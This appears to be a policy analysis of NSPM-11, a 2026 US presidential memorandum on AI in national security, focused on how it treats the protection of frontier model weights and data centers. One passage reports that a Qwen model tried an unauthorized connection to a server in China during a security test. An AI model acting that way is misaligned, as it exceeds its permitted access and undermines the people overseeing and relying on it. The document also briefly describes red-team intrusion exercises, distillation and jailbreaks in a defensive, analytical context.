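# NSPM-11 and the protection of US frontier AI models and data centers

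## What NSPM-11 is and which of its parts concern security

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), titled "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise", is a written order on artificial intelligence that President Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It is addressed to the national security "enterprise", which comprises the Department of War (the memorandum's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence community, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role.

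Most of Trump's order is about getting the newest commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers sooner, and from more than one supplier. A smaller part is about protecting the AI systems that the government uses and the AI that American companies build and own. The public text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has seven sections. Section 6 defines eleven terms, but not "frontier model" or "distillation".

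### Models, weights and the systems that hold them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To train one, a developer uses software that processes a vast amount of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model answers well. The weights contain what the model learned, so anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without getting the developer's permission or paying for the training. Running a trained model once to get an answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training did.

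Both activities take place in data centers, buildings that hold large numbers of specialized chips along with the power and cooling they need. Most customers of the leading American companies never receive the weights. They send requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program query another, and receive answers while the weights stay on a server that the developer or a cloud company controls. Someone without access to the weights can still copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves querying the model many times and training a second model on its answers.

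Security specialists commonly sort their aims into confidentiality (only authorised people can read something), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (it works when its users need it). Stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality, slipping false material into its training data damages integrity, and a power failure at a data center interrupts availability. Distillation fits less well because the copier may have only answers that the company sold in the ordinary way.

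HSToday's *Trump Signs National Security Memorandum to Strengthen Cybersecurity* describes national security systems as networks that process classified information or directly support military and intelligence missions. These systems have their own, stricter rules. A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). Under that memorandum, a Committee on National Security Systems issues binding directives to the agencies that own or operate such systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), as "National Manager", can also order emergency measures, even on systems that someone else runs for an agency.

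The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, lists agreements from May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on the Department of War's classified networks. The government's binding rules apply to a model on one of those networks because it is inside a national security system, but they normally don't apply to a copy with the same weights in the company's own commercial data center.

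### An order to officials

Presidents have issued national security directives since the years after the Second World War, often under new names. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), George W. Bush called his National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama called his Presidential Policy Directives. On January 20, 2025, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025) restored the name from Trump's first term and made these memoranda the means of communicating presidential decisions on national security. Many such directives stay secret for years or decades, but the White House published NSPM-11 at once, except for a classified annex that was to follow.

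NSPM-11 has the same legal force as an executive order. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that this is true of presidential directives generally, and that they stay in force under later presidents until one of them acts. For example, NSPM-11's predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, which Joe Biden signed in October 2024 to set policy on AI and national security, stayed in force until Trump formally rescinded it in section 3(f) of NSPM-11, more than sixteen months into his term.

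A directive needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. Trump opened NSPM-11 by invoking his authority under the Constitution and laws in general, without naming a statute, whereas in NSPM-12 he cited two sections of the US Code. General authority is enough for directing his own officials, but it is a weak basis for telling a private company how to guard its servers. Trump did not attempt that in NSPM-11, whose fifteen addressees are all senior officials.

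NSPM-11 affects companies through voluntary partnerships and through contracts. Section 4(c) offers security partnerships to "willing" firms. Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2, and this also applies to subcontractors. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn those policies into contract requirements.

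*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the order by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government combines contracts, partnerships and penalties because it depends on AI it does not own and cannot replicate. If he is right, the government's leverage over a company depends on how much that company wants government business. NSPM-11 imposes no duty on a developer that sells nothing to the agencies it covers, either directly or through another contractor.

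Section 7(b) limits the order further. Agencies carry it out only within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means with money that Congress has provided. The memorandum itself provides no funds, so an agency that wants engineers to help a company defend its servers has to pay for them from its current budget or ask Congress for more money. Congress can also refuse to fund the work. Richards cites appropriations laws that barred spending on a particular section of an executive order.

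Under section 7(c), NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer cannot sue for the threat intelligence offered in section 4(c), and nobody can sue because an agency missed a deadline. Richards notes that judges can still review agency actions that implement a presidential order and set them aside where they conflict with a statute. But a company that lost a contract under section 3(b) would have to base its case on some other law. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the president, who can press or dismiss his own officials, and on oversight by Congress.

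### The four pillars

Section 2 sets out the policy under four headings, which the White House calls pillars.

Section 2(a) requires agencies to adopt AI quickly. They must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and work closely enough with industry that national security staff get the most advanced frontier models "without delay".

Under section 2(b), on adaptation, agencies start with commercial or open-source products from many suppliers, large and small, and fit them to their needs. Where security or the mission rules out an off-the-shelf product, agencies may customise one or build their own, and should share the result with other agencies where possible.

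Most of NSPM-11's security content is in paragraph 2(c), on assurance. It requires AI that the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which section 6 defines. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance outside the conditions its makers intended. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct the system. Paragraph 2(c) also requires testing and security measures, and a guarantee that no vendor or adversary can disable or secretly change a system that troops depend on.

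Section 2(d), on accountability, prohibits the agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. Critics doubt that this will bind anyone. EPIC, a privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, is milder in his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz assessment. He finds more continuity than change from Biden's memorandum and says the problem is whether people trust this White House to carry out what it wrote.

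### The provisions that bear on protection

Ten operative provisions and two definitions matter for security. Seven of the ten carry a deadline of 90 or 120 days.

| Provision | What it does | Whose AI it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Requires agencies to test and secure the AI they adopt and to deny outsiders the power to disable it | The government's |
| 3(b) | Tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against section 2, with waivers of up to a year | Contractors' |
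| 3(c) | Calls for a policy on governing AI in national security systems | The government's |
| 3(d) | Promises a classified annex on sensitive national security issues | Not public |
| 4(b) | Calls for a roadmap for advanced computing, including high-security AI computing sites and a test range | The government's |
| 4(c) | Tells agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced American AI | Companies' |
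| 4(e) | Gives priority to intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States | Foreign |
| 4(f) | Starts exchanges of AI data and models across separate secure networks | The government's |
| 5(e) | Calls for a joint strategy and baseline AI security practices | The government's |
| 5(f) | Calls for standard methods of testing and verifying AI, including high-security systems | The government's |
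| 6(c) | Defines "AI security" as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability from design through deployment | Any |
| 6(d) | Defines the "AI technology stack", from chips and servers through data and models to applications | Any |

Section 4(f) is a sharing measure, but it is included here because each additional copy of a model must also be guarded. Section 4(e) doesn't protect anything by itself, but agencies that know what foreign developers can do can better judge what those developers would want to steal. Nguyen notes that Biden's framework sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body, for voluntary tests, while Trump's moves testing inside the national security agencies.

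The baseline practices in section 5(e) are for the national security enterprise, so they govern agencies. The section's stated purpose, to protect "America's most critical AI systems", could be misread as covering the whole industry. Of the ten operative provisions, only 4(c) plainly aims to protect the technology that companies keep for themselves, which makes its wording unusually important.

### What the text leaves out

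The public text of NSPM-11 does not contain the word "weights". Its definitions include them by implication, since "AI security" covers the whole technology stack, the stack includes "AI models and systems", and a model is little more than its weights and the code to run them. But the text does not expressly direct any official to prevent the theft of weights. The only threat section 4(c) names is "malicious distillation attacks", which copy a model without access to its weights.

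The text also sets no security standard for private developers. It does not require a minimum level of protection, reporting of thefts or inspections. The classified annex could address these points, but an annex to an order for officials would have the same difficulty binding companies. Section 6(b) defines "AI incident response" as how an organisation prepares for, detects and recovers from failures and attacks, but no other provision uses the term. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or the annex may use it.

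NSPM-11 contains even less about protecting data centers. The subject appears only in 4(c), where "enhancing the physical and cyber security of our Nation's data centers" is on a list of activities that the partnerships "may include". The definition of the stack also mentions "data center storage", and 4(b) covers high-security computing sites, but those sites are for the government's own use. Section 4(c) requires agencies to develop partnerships, but the listed activities are optional, so agencies could comply in full by sharing threat intelligence with a few companies, without doing any work on data centers.

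Press coverage could easily have made NSPM-11's security provisions seem stronger than they are. The subheading of Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) says the directive tells agencies "to guard frontier models and the data centers that power them". "Guard" suggests a protective force with a mandate, whereas NSPM-11 provides for help to companies that want it. The article itself is closer to the text and describes officials working with companies on security. The White House fact sheet is more modest, giving the subject one sentence, about "new partnerships with willing private-sector companies", and does not mention data centers, weights or distillation. The Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) led with faster military adoption, civil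 liberties and autonomous weapons.

NSPM-11 is also easy to confuse with the executive order on AI that Trump signed three days earlier, on June 2. According to Government Executive, that order encourages developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release. Crowell & Moring also mention a proposed clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Both measures are voluntary, like the partnerships in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, but neither is part of NSPM-11.

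## Assigning the work: agencies, authorities and deadlines

NSPM-11 divides its security work among eleven named officials and one committee, and puts no single person in charge. Most of the tasks were due on September 3 or October 3, 2026, 90 and 120 days after Trump signed it. The table follows the White House's published text because some summaries differ from it, for example by giving 120 days instead of 90 for the computing roadmap in section 4(b). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists the bodies with timed tasks but omits the Department of Energy, which shares the lead on two security tasks.

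| Provision | Lead officials | Others with a say | Due | Product | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence (DNI), heads of other agencies with national security systems | None named | No date; agencies report each waiver within 30 days | Ended contracts, or waivers | APST and National Security Adviser (waivers only) |
| 3(c) | Committee on National Security Systems, budget director | Coordination: APST. Consultation: intelligence agencies | September 3 | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | None named |
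| 3(d) | None named | None named | September 3 | Classified annex | None named |
| 4(b) | APST, budget director | Coordination: War, Energy, DNI, NSA director. Consultation: other agencies | September 3 | Computing roadmap | None named |
| 4(c) | War, Energy, DNI, NSA director | Consultation: APST | October 3 | Partnerships with willing companies | None named |
| 4(e) | DNI; Secretary of State for the work with allies | Coordination: intelligence agencies | No date | Intelligence on foreign AI; a strategy for sharing it | Allies and partners, as appropriate |
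| 4(f) | DNI, War, Energy, NSA director | None named | October 3 | Start of data and model exchanges | None named |
| 5(e) | DNI, War, NSA director | Coordination: Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury | October 3 | Joint strategy and baseline security practices | APST, budget director, National Cyber Director, National Security Adviser |
| 5(f) | War (through the NSA director), DNI | None named | October 3 | Standard testing methods | APST, National Cyber Director |

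"APST" is the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the president's science adviser. In federal drafting, an official who must act "in coordination with" another usually needs that person's agreement, while one who must act "in consultation with" another only has to give that person a chance to comment. NSPM-11 does not define either phrase. If Trump used them in the usual way, Homeland Security can delay the baseline practices, but the APST can only advise on the partnerships.

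Apart from the waivers, only the products of sections 5(e) and 5(f) go to the White House for review. The memorandum requires no report on the partnerships in section 4(c), so the four lead officials need not tell anyone how many companies joined or what help they got.

The deadlines also require different things. The governance policy had to be issued, and so ready for agencies to follow, by September 3. The baseline practices only had to be ready for review by October 3, and NSPM-11 sets no time limit for the review. A lack of published practices in late October would therefore not show whether anyone had missed a deadline.

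### The NSA's two roles

The director of the NSA has a part in five of the nine tasks but is not among the fifteen addressees. The agency belongs to the Department of War and is one of the intelligence agencies that the DNI oversees, so both of the director's superiors received the order. NSA staff intercept foreign communications and help defend the government's secret networks, so they see foreign hackers' methods through both kinds of work, which few companies can do.

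General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, more than a year before Biden's memorandum. He placed it inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already gave defense contractors threat information and free security services. In April 2024 the new center worked with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies of four allied countries to publish guidance on deploying AI systems securely, but private companies did not have to follow it.

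The director is also National Manager for national security systems, a role that dates from a 1990 presidential directive. Its powers include issuing emergency orders, a power Trump confirmed in NSPM-12. NSPM-11 invokes the National Manager's authorities in section 4(f), on model exchanges, and section 5(e), on baseline practices. Section 4(c), which concerns systems that belong to companies, refers instead to the AI Security Center, which has no authority to give companies orders.

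Section 4(c) does not make clear whether a company would deal with one office or several. Four officials are to develop partnerships, and the phrase "through the AI Security Center" comes directly after the last of them, the NSA director. If the phrase applies to all four, a company would deal only with the center. If it applies only to the NSA director, the other three (War, Energy and the DNI) could each run their own program. The second reading seems more likely, because the section ends with an instruction for agencies to coordinate and "deconflict" their dealings with industry, which they would hardly need if everything went through one center.

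### What the other bodies bring

The Secretary of War has the largest budget and the most contracts, so he has influence over companies that want military business. Trump assigned the contract terminations in 3(b) using the division of responsibility in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The Secretary decides for military systems, the DNI for intelligence systems, and other agency heads for the national security systems they run. Section 3(b) does not make one official's decision binding on the others, so a company could lose its Pentagon contracts and keep its intelligence contracts.

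The Department of Energy's national laboratories operate some of the world's largest supercomputers and have guarded nuclear weapons designs for decades. They already do classified work alongside private contractors, which is close to what section 4(c) calls for. Section 4(d) also directs the Secretary of Energy to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, which Trump began in November 2025. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of NSPM-11, describes the program as joining the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud systems and federal data.

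The APST has a role in six of the nine tasks, more than the NSA director, but does not run an agency. As a White House adviser, the APST can press departments for their work and take disputes to the president. The budget director has more leverage because agencies need his approval for their spending requests and NSPM-11 provides no money. This leverage matters most for the computing roadmap, which the two officials lead, because without a budget request the roadmap would only list buildings the government wants.

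Homeland Security and Treasury appear in only one of the nine tasks, as coordinators of the baseline practices. That is unsurprising for Treasury, which handles cybersecurity policy for banks and chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments. The text does not say which of these responsibilities led Trump to include it. Homeland Security's small role is harder to explain, since the department includes CISA, the civilian agency that helps private operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend their networks. Section 4(c) gives CISA no part in helping AI companies do the same.

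### Intelligence on foreign AI

Section 4(e) directs the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the national security, economic security or competitiveness of the United States. The DNI sets priorities for the intelligence agencies, so this affects what the CIA, the NSA and others work on. The directive covers every layer of AI from chips to applications, how foreigners use AI, and foreign "AI governance and policies". Another country's AI regulation could therefore become an intelligence target if officials thought it threatened American competitiveness.

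Private researchers have reported the kind of finding the DNI might want. A letter of November 17, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), cites a report by the AI company Cohere that a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to make an unauthorized connection to a server in China during a security test. According to the letter, this does not establish deliberate malice. Intelligence agencies might be able to find out whether it was deliberate by looking for evidence of who built the behavior in and why.

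The Secretary of State is to prepare a strategy for sharing the DNI's findings with allies. Analysts at Fudan University, a Chinese institution with a stake in the matter, expect Washington to use the findings to label foreign AI as risky and rally other governments against it. Theirs is a fair reading, since the provision pairs threat assessments with diplomacy.

As a protective measure, section 4(e) has an odd gap. It covers foreign AI, but not a foreign spy service's plan to steal an American model. Officials could still argue that a rival's dependence on stolen weights belongs in any assessment of that rival's technology, and spying on American companies is a longstanding counterintelligence concern regardless of NSPM-11.

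### Addressees without a task, and the absence of Commerce

NSPM-11 assigns no task by name to three of its fifteen addressees: the Attorney General, the director of the CIA and the director of the FBI. Some general instructions still apply to them. Section 3(e), for example, covers the CIA director because it directs the heads of intelligence agencies to bring their guidance into line with the memorandum. The FBI's lack of a task is the most surprising, because the bureau investigates computer intrusions and the theft of trade secrets for foreign governments, and would therefore handle the theft of a frontier model from a US company.

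The memorandum is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. His department administers export controls, which limit which foreigners may receive which technology, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. When the department renamed and refocused the center in June 2025, it called CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. A month later, the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) included CAISI and Homeland Security among the bodies that were to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, but neither has a role in the partnerships under 4(c).

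NSPM-11 gives no reason for leaving Commerce out. The list includes Treasury, which is not a military or intelligence agency either, so that distinction does not seem to explain the omission. Section 6(h) also defines the national security enterprise to include any agency that serves "a national security role", and Commerce's control of exports to foreign armies seems to qualify.

Commerce soon showed that it could act without the memorandum. Fudan University's analysis cites press reports that on June 12, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. Lutnick wrote that two of the company's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, were now subject to export controls everywhere outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it. The department feared that military or intelligence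 users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Anthropic disabled access worldwide and sent technical staff to work with the department on restoring it.

The same analysis reports that the NSA went on using an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, and infers that the two agencies are in conflict, with Commerce worried about leaks and the NSA valuing what the models can do. The evidence for a conflict is thin, because the government can consistently bar foreigners from one model and use another itself. The episode does show that a department with no place in NSPM-11 took a more drastic step over frontier models, within days, than anything NSPM-11 authorizes. But the department used an export control, which is a blunt tool for protecting models. It stops a law-abiding company from serving foreign customers and may add to the penalties for a thief, but it does not make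 a server harder to break into.

### What changed from Biden's memorandum

Commerce had a central place in the order that Trump replaced, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. Its addressees included the Secretary of Commerce, the Vice President and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, none of whom are on Trump's list.

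NSM-25 dealt with foreign threats to American AI more directly than NSPM-11 does. In it, Biden told his National Security Council staff and the DNI's office to review the country's intelligence priorities so that agencies would better detect foreign intelligence threats to the AI industry and related industries such as chipmaking. The DNI's office, working with Commerce and other departments, also had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. The departments then had to keep reducing those risks. Trump mentions a "secure and resilient supply chain" in the opening section of NSPM-11 but assigns nobody to find its weak points.

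Biden's text also defined "critical technical artifacts" as information that would make a model's abilities much cheaper to copy or use, and gave the weights of a trained model as the main example. It directed the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to such information. NSPM-11 has no equivalent term.

For developers, the biggest difference was whom they dealt with. NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor at Commerce, the government's primary contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. The NSA's AI Security Center had the narrower job of developing classified tests, in coordination with the institute, of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. A month later Commerce created an interagency group called TRAINS, chaired by the institute. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, wrote that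 the group's members would work together to identify, measure and manage national security concerns arising from AI. NSPM-11 leaves out the civilian body, which had led this work, and gives the NSA, previously a contributor, a share of the lead.

Section 3(f) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which ended both the order to map the supply chain and the presidential instruction that made a Commerce body the main contact for testing. The first product of the mapping had been due in April 2025, three months into Trump's term. But much of what Biden relied on did not depend on his memorandum. Export controls and the review of foreign investments rest on statutes, the AI Security Center is older than NSM-25, and Commerce had reshaped the AI Safety Institute into CAISI by its own decision. Under section 7(a), nothing in NSPM-11 impairs the authority the law gives any department. Commerce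 therefore kept its powers and CAISI but lost its formal place in the national security plan.

### New officials and a second clock

The DNI leads or co-leads six of the nine tasks, but the current DNI, Jay Clayton, was not in office when Trump signed the memorandum in June. His confirmation hearing took place on July 15, according to the photograph caption in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That was 40 days into the schedule and 50 days before the first deadline.

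On October 4, the day after NSPM-11's last deadline, an Associated Press story in Fortune reported that Trump had put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The next day, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

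The task force adopted its charter on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started another 120-day period, which ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned the president's council of science advisers to write a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force has no new powers, and Gold's later article, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026), describes it as trying to use current law to get companies to behave responsibly.

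Michael has the task most relevant to protection. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), he will build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". NSPM-11 contains no such reporting system, so Michael's would fill a gap if companies use it.

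Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, seems to favor putting more pressure on companies than NSPM-11 does. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), published the day Trump signed the memorandum, reported his view that companies must safeguard their own models. In a later interview, covered in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. The Commerce Department administers export controls, so Michael was threatening companies with another department's power. A developer deciding whether to join a "willing" partnership under 4(c) might reasonably wonder how free the choice is.

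The task force also complicates the reporting lines in NSPM-11. Under the memorandum, the DNI helps draft the baseline practices and submits them to the APST for review. But the DNI has also led AI policy for the White House since October, so the APST is reviewing the work of an official with a stronger mandate from the president.

Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is missing again. In a November 17 letter, the Senate Commerce Committee urges Clayton to bring in CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (CAISI's parent body) and the national laboratories. The letter addresses AI-assisted attacks on software in general rather than the theft of models, but it names the two civilian bodies that NSPM-11 left out of its partnerships.

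### A test case: a suspected intrusion

NSPM-11 does not specify which agency a frontier developer should call if it suspects that a foreign government is stealing its model weights. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Obama issued in 2016, comes closer. For significant cyber incidents, it gave the FBI the lead in investigating, Homeland Security the lead in helping victims repair and protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the lead in intelligence support. NSPM-11 does not mention or rescind that directive.

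The sensible first call is therefore to the FBI, which can seek warrants, trace the traffic through other companies' servers and open a counterintelligence case. CISA can help find out how the intruder got in and what else is at risk. If the company has a partnership with the AI Security Center, it may call the NSA as well, and NSA analysts may recognise the intruder's tools from their work abroad. The reporting system that Michael is to build would give the company another place to report the intrusion. If the company has a Pentagon contract, standard terms require it to notify the Department of War within 72 hours if the intrusion affects a system that holds protected defense information.

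The NSA director, as National Manager, can order emergency measures for a server that runs a model for an agency as part of a national security system. If the same weights are on an ordinary commercial server, no official named in NSPM-11 can order the company to disconnect it, let investigators in or even report an incident. The FBI can get a court order for evidence, but that wouldn't let it direct the company's defense.

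The duty to "deconflict" would help somewhat. In government usage, the word means checking that one agency's activity does not interfere with another's. Section 4(c) imposes the duty on "agencies", which section 2(b) defines broadly as executive departments and agencies, so it arguably covers the FBI, CISA and Commerce even though none of them is a lead. At best, the company would get one joint visit instead of four, and the NSA would learn that the FBI had already copied the server's logs. But the duty applies only "when practicable", and it is hardest to meet in the first hours of an intrusion.

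It also does not specify who decides if the agencies and the company disagree about how to respond to an intrusion. FBI agents may want to leave the intruder connected for a few days to identify them. NSA analysts may object to any step that would reveal how they recognised the intruder's tools. The company will probably want to cut the connection at once, before the intruder copies more of the weights. On a commercial server, that decision belongs to the company unless a court intervenes.

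## Building security partnerships with AI companies

Section 4(c) gave its four lead officials until October 3, 2026, to develop security partnerships with AI companies. The word "shall" required the officials to try, but the companies had to be "willing". If every leading developer had declined, the officials could have argued that making an offer was enough. The text does not define a partnership, so a signed agreement or a monthly phone call would seem to qualify.

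The White House text lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may" include: sharing threat intelligence, joint AI red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, joint security research, better protection for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. The amount a company has to reveal varies widely, from nothing when it receives a warning to its weakest points in a red-team exercise.

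### Threat intelligence

NSA analysts might see a foreign hacking group register a web address that imitates a developer's login page. If they share this with the developer, its security staff can block the address and search their logs for employees who visited it. A company sees only its own network, so it would rarely discover such preparations by itself.

The simplest way to pass on a warning is to publish it. On October 8, the NSA (2026) joined the FBI and others in publishing an advisory on how hackers linked to the Chinese government steal sensitive data. A month earlier, US officials had issued an advisory on distillation. But hackers also read these advisories and can change their tools in response.

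A private warning avoids that problem but is more likely to contain classified information, which an employee can read only with a security clearance. To get an employee cleared, a company needs a sponsor and an official reason. The investigation can take months, and with rare exceptions only US citizens qualify.

Suppose a developer's head of security has a clearance and reads, in a secure room, that a foreign spy service has infiltrated the company through one of its suppliers. She is not allowed to tell the uncleared engineers who manage that supplier's software, and if she cuts the supplier off without explanation, she may alert the spies. Agencies try to solve this by writing a second version of the report without the secret details. This protects the source, but it may also leave out the supplier's name, which the company needed to know.

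Sharing in the other direction raises legal problems. A developer that hands over its logs may reveal customers' data and face lawsuits. Rivals that share information with each other may worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Congress dealt with much of this in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of an attack for security purposes.

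The act is a poor fit for NSPM-11's partnerships. With narrow exceptions, it protects a company from lawsuits for sharing information with the government only if the company uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, but section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gives that department no role. The act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which might include some distillation. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and has since revived it for only months at a time, so companies cannot rely on it for a long partnership.

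### Red-team exercises

In security, a "red team" is a group that imitates an attacker. In an exercise at an AI company, government hackers might try to trick an employee into giving up a password, move from that person's laptop to the servers used for training, and copy a file that stands in for the model's weights. Afterwards, they compare their record of the attack with what the defenders noticed. AI developers also use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave, for example by getting past its safeguards. NSPM-11 does not define the term, so agencies could count either activity as a "joint AI red-team exercise", but only a simulated break-in tests whether a thief could get the weights.

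The report on such an exercise describes how to break into the company, so a developer that takes part has to trust the agencies to keep it safe. The agencies' own systems can be hacked too. In November 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported a hack of an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the DNI's office.

The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so if it finds a flaw in widely used software at a developer, it may want to exploit that flaw elsewhere. An interagency process decides whether the government discloses such flaws or keeps them secret. Section 4(c) does not bar agencies from using what they learn for other purposes, such as decisions about contracts. A cautious company would want a written agreement on who sees the results and what they may do with them.

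### Vetting staff

An employee with legitimate access to a model can do more damage than most hackers. Some job applicants also lie about their identity. Nextgov/FCW reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs.

NSPM-11 does not specify how agencies would help with vetting. They could teach a company's investigators to spot false identities, check names against government records, or process selected employees for security clearances. Training raises few difficulties. Checking names against intelligence files is riskier, because an employee flagged because of a classified record may never learn why, and the company may have to decide whether to dismiss someone on evidence it has not seen.

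Employment law limits how a company can screen its staff on its own initiative. Federal law bars most private employers from giving staff lie-detector tests, which the NSA gives its own employees. It also generally bars them from rejecting citizens, permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it. An AI developer could therefore break the law by choosing to hire only US citizens for its most sensitive work, but might not if a government contract required it.

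American AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in China, and employees can be pressured through relatives there. But strict vetting can push talented people to a rival country. US officials revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile program. A narrower approach is to vet only the people who can copy weights or change security settings, which would exempt most researchers.

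### Joint research and data centers

The joint research in section 4(c) is for security problems "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". A plausible example is finding out whether a foreign intelligence service could tamper with a chip before delivery, since the best evidence of how spies do this is secret and the national laboratories have the equipment to look for tampering. Such projects take time, so a developer may replace its servers before the results arrive.

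Joint research can also change who controls the results. The main executive order on classification, which Obama issued in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. It normally does not cover a company's independent discoveries. But if the company's researchers make a discovery under a government contract, officials may be able to classify it, and some of the researchers might then lose access to their own work.

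To protect a data center, agencies need a partner that controls it. A developer that rents servers from a cloud company often cannot invite government inspectors into the building, change its locks or see who repairs the cooling system. Agencies would then have to involve the cloud company and perhaps its landlord, and either could refuse.

### Support like that given to defense contractors

Companies can qualify for free services from the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center if they have a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or hold non-public Pentagon information.

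One service filters the lookups that a computer makes to turn a web address into the numerical address of a server. If an employee clicks a link to a site that hackers are known to use, the service blocks the lookup and the page never loads. Another scans the parts of a company's network that are visible from the internet and lists their weaknesses, with those that hackers are exploiting near the top. The NSA also shares non-public threat information with participants and offers some of them automated tests that try to break into their networks.

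These services are most useful to small suppliers with few security staff. A leading AI developer can buy similar filtering and scanning, but the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers is harder to buy. Filtering and scanning do little to stop a trusted employee from copying a file or a customer from distilling a model. Developers with Pentagon contracts could probably get the services before NSPM-11, so "technical support similar to that" would make the most difference to a company without such a contract.

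### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns a different exchange, in which companies give the government early access to their models. It gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up two things in consultation with other offices.

A classified process measures how good a model is at hacking. The NSA director, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A separate, voluntary framework lets developers ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get it early.

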